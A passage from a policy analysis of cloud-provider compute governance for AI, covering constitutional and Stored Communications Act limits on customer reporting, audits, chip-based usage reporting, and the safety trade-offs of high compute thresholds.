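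The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applies to the government, not to private companies. It covers a cloud provider that looks through customers' files only if the provider is acting for the government. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned files for images of child abuse. The law required Google to report such images if it found them, but not to search for them. Lu thinks the same reasoning would cover the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which would have required providers to report only the training runs they knew about. If a rule made providers search training data, they would probably be acting for the government, and customers could object that the search needed a warrant.

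Customers would also have to show that they could reasonably expect privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let them hold their own encryption keys, and offer "confidential computing", which processes data in a sealed part of the chip that the provider cannot see into. Lu compares encryption to a locked container. The law professor Orin Kerr has argued that it is closer to writing in a foreign language, which does not create a right to privacy. Lu's comparison is stronger, because a foreign language can be learned while a good key cannot be guessed, and the Supreme Court has since given extra protection to mobile phones and the location records they generate. But no court has settled the question for data held in the cloud.

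Usage figures have much weaker protection. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the telephone numbers they dial, because callers give those numbers to the telephone company. Names, payments and chip-hours are similar, since a customer has to give them to the provider.

The provider has a separate argument under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. Under a test from 1985, the government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if doing so is not too burdensome. A report that a customer used 10,000 chips in March would pass, but judges might apply a stricter test to a report that the customer's model could help hackers, because that is an opinion about something the provider may not be able to see. The 2024 proposal called for such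 opinions, at least until Commerce published technical conditions.

Lu also argues that the government could not force providers to write software that breaks their own encryption, because code can be a form of speech. Apple and the FBI fought over this in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple's help to open a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got in another way before the courts decided. Other scholars reply that purely functional code expresses nothing. This is the least secure part of the analysis, so a legislature that wants to prevent inspection should say so in the law rather than rely on this argument.

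The constitutional line would help to keep officials away from Calder's recordings, mostly through the provider's own rights, since foreigners abroad cannot rely on the US Constitution. It would not protect the directors' home addresses, which are plain facts and are usually what a tax office or police force would want. Thin data therefore blocks uses that depend on the content of a customer's work, such as copyright claims over training data, but not uses that depend on identity.

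A provider could also weaken the protection by changing its terms of service. American courts disagree about whether customers who accept such terms have agreed to a search. One court held in 2020 that a Microsoft customer had agreed to one.

### Records that stay with the provider

Leaving records with companies limits how an agency can use them, because it must at least know which customer it wants before it asks, whereas it could search its own database for anything. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim, Janet Egan and six co-authors suggest that providers should often keep the records themselves and hand them over only when existing law requires it. They would make an exception for very large training runs, which regulators might want to hear about automatically.

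Commerce tried this division in 2024. Providers would have kept the identity files and sent Commerce reports on foreign customers' training runs. The reports raised a problem under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the main American law on the privacy of data held by online services.

Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, set out the conflict. Richard Salgado ran Google's dealings with law enforcement for 13 years, and Robert Litt was the top lawyer for the American intelligence agencies. Their argument has four steps:

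1. The act covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services". Commerce's definition of a cloud provider is almost the same.
2. Such a company may not give customer information to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, except in a few cases such as the customer's consent or a danger to life.
3. Commerce would have required the same information, including names, addresses and means of payment, without any of these.
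4. A regulation or executive order cannot override an act of Congress. The emergency-powers law behind the proposal is older and more general than the privacy act, and Congress never wrote an exception for emergencies that a president declares.

Several industry groups and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, made the same objection. Commerce had not mentioned the problem in its proposal, and it has never had to respond to the objection because it never finished the rule.

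The act mostly affects how officials get the files, and would not have stopped Commerce from making providers collect them. CDT (2024), the digital rights group's comment, explains that a subpoena is enough for a customer's name, address and payment details, while the log of internet addresses may require a court order. Some agencies can issue subpoenas without a judge's approval, and in terrorism and espionage cases the FBI can use a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge either. The act therefore blocks automatic reports and bulk searches of everybody's records, but an agency with an investigation and a name can get most of a file fairly easily.

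Congress could remove the conflict by amending the act. Commerce might also try to make consent to reporting a condition of renting servers, though customers would have a good case that they did not consent freely.

Hackers can still steal files that are kept with providers. CDT thought two years was too long to keep data on every foreign customer, and noted that European privacy law often requires companies to delete personal data they are not using. American rules could then require Calder's provider to keep a file while European law required it to delete parts of it. CDT also asked Commerce to make providers promptly destroy the documents that Americans submitted to prove their status. Early destruction is probably the strongest protection, because a government cannot lose or misuse files that no longer exist.

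The main drawback for safety is that if providers report nothing on their own initiative, officials may hear about a dangerous training run only after it is over. Keeping files separate also makes it harder to notice a developer who has divided a run among several companies. Congress could reduce both problems with a narrow exception to the 1986 act for runs above a high threshold, which would affect perhaps a few dozen companies.

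### Who can change the rules

In 2024 Commerce planned to decide in later notices which AI models would be covered, and in 2026 BIS brought rented chips under export control before the public could comment. Agencies can act this quickly because Congress has already given them broad powers.

Critics of the 2024 proposal thought Commerce had exceeded those powers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents internet and technology companies, argued that by making providers question everyone, Commerce would be regulating dealings between Americans, which the emergency-powers law did not allow (CCIA, 2024).

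If Congress alone could add a purpose to the checks, officials could not add one by notice and would have to make their case in public and win a vote. That would not guarantee narrow rules, though; Congress rewrote the purpose of the bank-records law within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks. A president may also find another law to use, as the administration did when it turned from emergency powers to export control.

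Updating thresholds quickly does help safety, though. In comments on a draft report on advanced AI that California had commissioned, the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argued that any threshold will become obsolete, so lawmakers should make definitions easy to update. But a threshold protects small customers less when it is easier to update.

Congress could fix the purposes of the checks, decide who may see the records and set a floor below which no agency may lower the threshold. The agency would adjust the threshold within those limits as technology changed. A floor of 10^25 operations a year would leave Calder out, because its 200 chips can perform at most 6.3 × 10^24 a year.

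Separate rules for hacking and AI would also limit officials. BSA, a trade association of software companies, supported customer checks aimed at the most capable AI models but wanted Commerce to write separate rules for President Trump's order against hackers and President Biden's order on AI. Egan and Heim had wanted to merge the two. With separate rules, a file collected to catch hackers would not automatically be available to AI regulators, and widening one scheme would not widen the other. However, providers would have to run two systems, and nobody would be looking at both sets of records when a known hacker started to train a large model.

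### Audits and published counts

Slack and colleagues noted that the 2024 proposal included audits by providers and by outside firms. But the auditors would have checked whether providers had identified their customers properly, not what officials did with the files.

Audits of that type can lead providers to keep more customer records. CDT expected many providers to keep copies of passports so that they could later show an auditor that they had examined them. If an auditor can fine a company for asking customers for too little information but never for keeping too much, the company has a reason to keep more than it needs.

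Limiting secondary use would require an auditor independent of the agencies to examine their requests for files. A log would record, for each request, the agency's name, the suspected offence, the legal power used and the number of customers affected. The auditor would compare a sample of entries with the case files and publish yearly totals for each purpose. If 37 of 40 requests concerned fraud, legislators would know that a scheme meant for catastrophic risk was being used mainly to investigate fraud.

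Published counts don't block any purpose by themselves, but they make misuse harder to deny and give a court or legislature something to act on. Officials could get around them by describing every case as "national security", keeping the requests classified, or phoning the provider without making a formal request. An auditor could catch the mislabelling by reading the case files, but would probably miss the phone calls unless providers had to log them.

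Having an auditor publish the number of requests and the reasons for them reduces safety very little. The main danger is that a large customer might recognise itself in the figures. If only a dozen companies are above the threshold, an entry such as "one request, for suspected weapons work" could warn the suspect. The auditor could reduce this risk by publishing the figures a year late or as a range.

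The government needs a similar check on providers, especially where the provider and the AI developer are the same company or close partners. Heim and his co-authors point out that both would then profit from hiding a training run, and they suggest spot checks and protection for whistleblowers.

### Reports from the chip itself

AI chips could report on their own use, so providers would not have to look into customers' work. Lu suggests that firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could measure how much computing a customer did and where, and report only that. A regulator would learn, for example, that 200 chips in Dublin performed a certain number of operations in March, without seeing any recordings.

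*Governing Through the Cloud* describes a more ambitious version, in which a customer runs a program in a sealed part of the chip and the chip produces a proof that the program ran as described. A developer could use such a proof to convince a regulator that it had run a particular safety test on its model, or had left a particular dataset out of training, without handing over the model or the data. Nvidia's H100 already has such a sealed area. As of 2024, nobody had shown that these proofs would work reliably for large training runs.

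The technique protects privacy, but it would also remove an obstacle to using the checks to enforce copyright. Today a cloud provider cannot tell whether a customer has trained a model on a pirated novel. If chips could prove which datasets a customer used, a legislature could require that proof from every developer, and copyright owners would surely ask for it. The proof would reveal nothing else about the customer's work, but the government could check many more things.

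Chips could also restrict use, not just report it. Heim and Egan noted in a footnote to their 2023 comment that mechanisms built into chips might one day "enforce specific use and user restrictions". A government that had persuaded manufacturers to include a usage meter might later ask them to add a remote off switch. It could then use the switch against a sanctioned company, a foreign rival or a publisher like Linden Post, the invented site run by Belarusian journalists in exile. If the manufacturer can change the firmware over the internet, the change could reach a very large number of chips in a few days, possibly without customers knowing.

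Manufacturers could reduce this danger by building the meter so that no update can change it, and by letting outsiders inspect its design. But if the meter can't be changed, they couldn't repair a flaw once somebody found a way to cheat it. Alternatively, every update could require approval from two bodies, such as the manufacturer and a court-appointed auditor. Either way, chips already in data centres would not have the new meter, so a regulator would still have to rely on providers for several years.

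### What a narrow scheme would miss

*Governing Through the Cloud* makes the best case for collecting more data, in its description of a cloud provider's duties. As a record keeper, the provider would save details of large customers and their usage, so that investigators could trace a harmful model back to its developer. As a verifier, it would check who the customer was and whether its use of the chips matched what it had declared. As an enforcer, it could shut down a training run that broke the rules, or withhold chips until the customer proved that it had notified the government. The 2024 proposal gave the government power to have foreign customers cut off for hacking, but not for training a model that might become dangerous.

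Much of the verification would work with limited data. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, and those chips communicate mostly with each other. Chips that serve a finished model send answers to many outside addresses and may be less busy at night. In one experiment, software using only technical measurements such as processor load identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten types of AI model a job involved.

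Heim and his co-authors warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. If a provider handled 100,000 jobs a year, ten of them very large training runs, software that was wrong about one job in 20 would raise about 5,000 false alarms. Checking only the 200 largest jobs would reduce that to about ten. A high threshold can therefore make the checks more useful as well as less intrusive.

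Splitting a run among providers to stay below the threshold would also be hard. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above what today's models need, a developer of the next generation would have to use more than ten companies. Few companies could supply that much compute, and a run spread over so many would be slow and awkward to manage. A government with enough money might still try.

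A small model trained for a dangerous purpose is hard to detect. Biden's order set a much lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A customer with 200 chips could reach that threshold in six days, and in the provider's records the run would look the same as a week of Calder's work on dictation software.

A provider could tell the two apart only by asking the customer, inspecting the customer's work, or obtaining proof from the chips. A malicious customer would lie. Inspection would raise the constitutional problems that Lu describes and reveal whatever else the customer was doing. Proof from the chips might work one day, but it would serve copyright owners as well as biosecurity officials. The limited data that hinders a film studio looking for infringement would also hinder an official looking for a bioweapon.

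How much safety is lost with a high threshold depends on which models develop dangerous abilities first. Heim and his co-authors expect new abilities, and their risks, to emerge first in models trained with a great deal of compute. If they are right, a high threshold misses little at the start, because the first model able to do serious harm will come from a training run that the checks cover. The developer or a regulator could then discover the danger and prepare for versions that need less compute.

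The protection weakens as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and the government would have to cut the threshold to an eighth to keep covering it. Ordinary customers would also be using more compute. If their use doubled every year, a company that began at one sixty-fourth of the original threshold would reach the new one at the end of the third year. A government that kept lowering the threshold to cover the same dangerous ability would eventually be checking most of the industry.

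It would be better to treat a high threshold as early warning than as a permanent barrier. Once a dangerous ability takes little compute to develop, safety will have to depend more on other safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or limiting access to dangerous biological data. Those safeguards affect fewer innocent customers than checking everyone who rents a few hundred chips. If they proved weak, the case for lowering the threshold or collecting more revealing data would become much stronger.

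| Design choice | What it blocks | Way round it | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High compute threshold | Use against ordinary hackers, pirate sites and propagandists | Officials lower the number, or collect lists of customers just below it | Misses small dangerous models, and more of them as training gets cheaper |
| Usage figures only | Copyright claims over training data; policing of what models write | Providers change their terms of service; legislators require declarations | A dangerous run looks like a harmless run of the same size |
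| Records stay with the provider, and officials need legal process | Automatic reports and bulk searches | Subpoenas issued without a judge; consent clauses; a new exception from Congress | Officials may learn of a run too late or miss one split among providers |
| Congress sets the purposes and a floor for the threshold | New purposes added by an agency's notice | Another law with broader powers; a hurried vote after an attack | Slower response to a new danger |
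| Separate rules for hacking and for AI | Automatic use of one set of files for the other purpose | Officials merge the databases later | Links between the two may go unnoticed |
| Outside audit and published counts | Nothing directly, but they expose other uses | Vague categories, classified requests, telephone calls | Very small, if auditors delay figures that could warn a suspect |
| Reports from the chip | Inspection of customers' work by the provider | New firmware that reports more or blocks users | Unproven technology; older chips lack it; customers may tamper with it |
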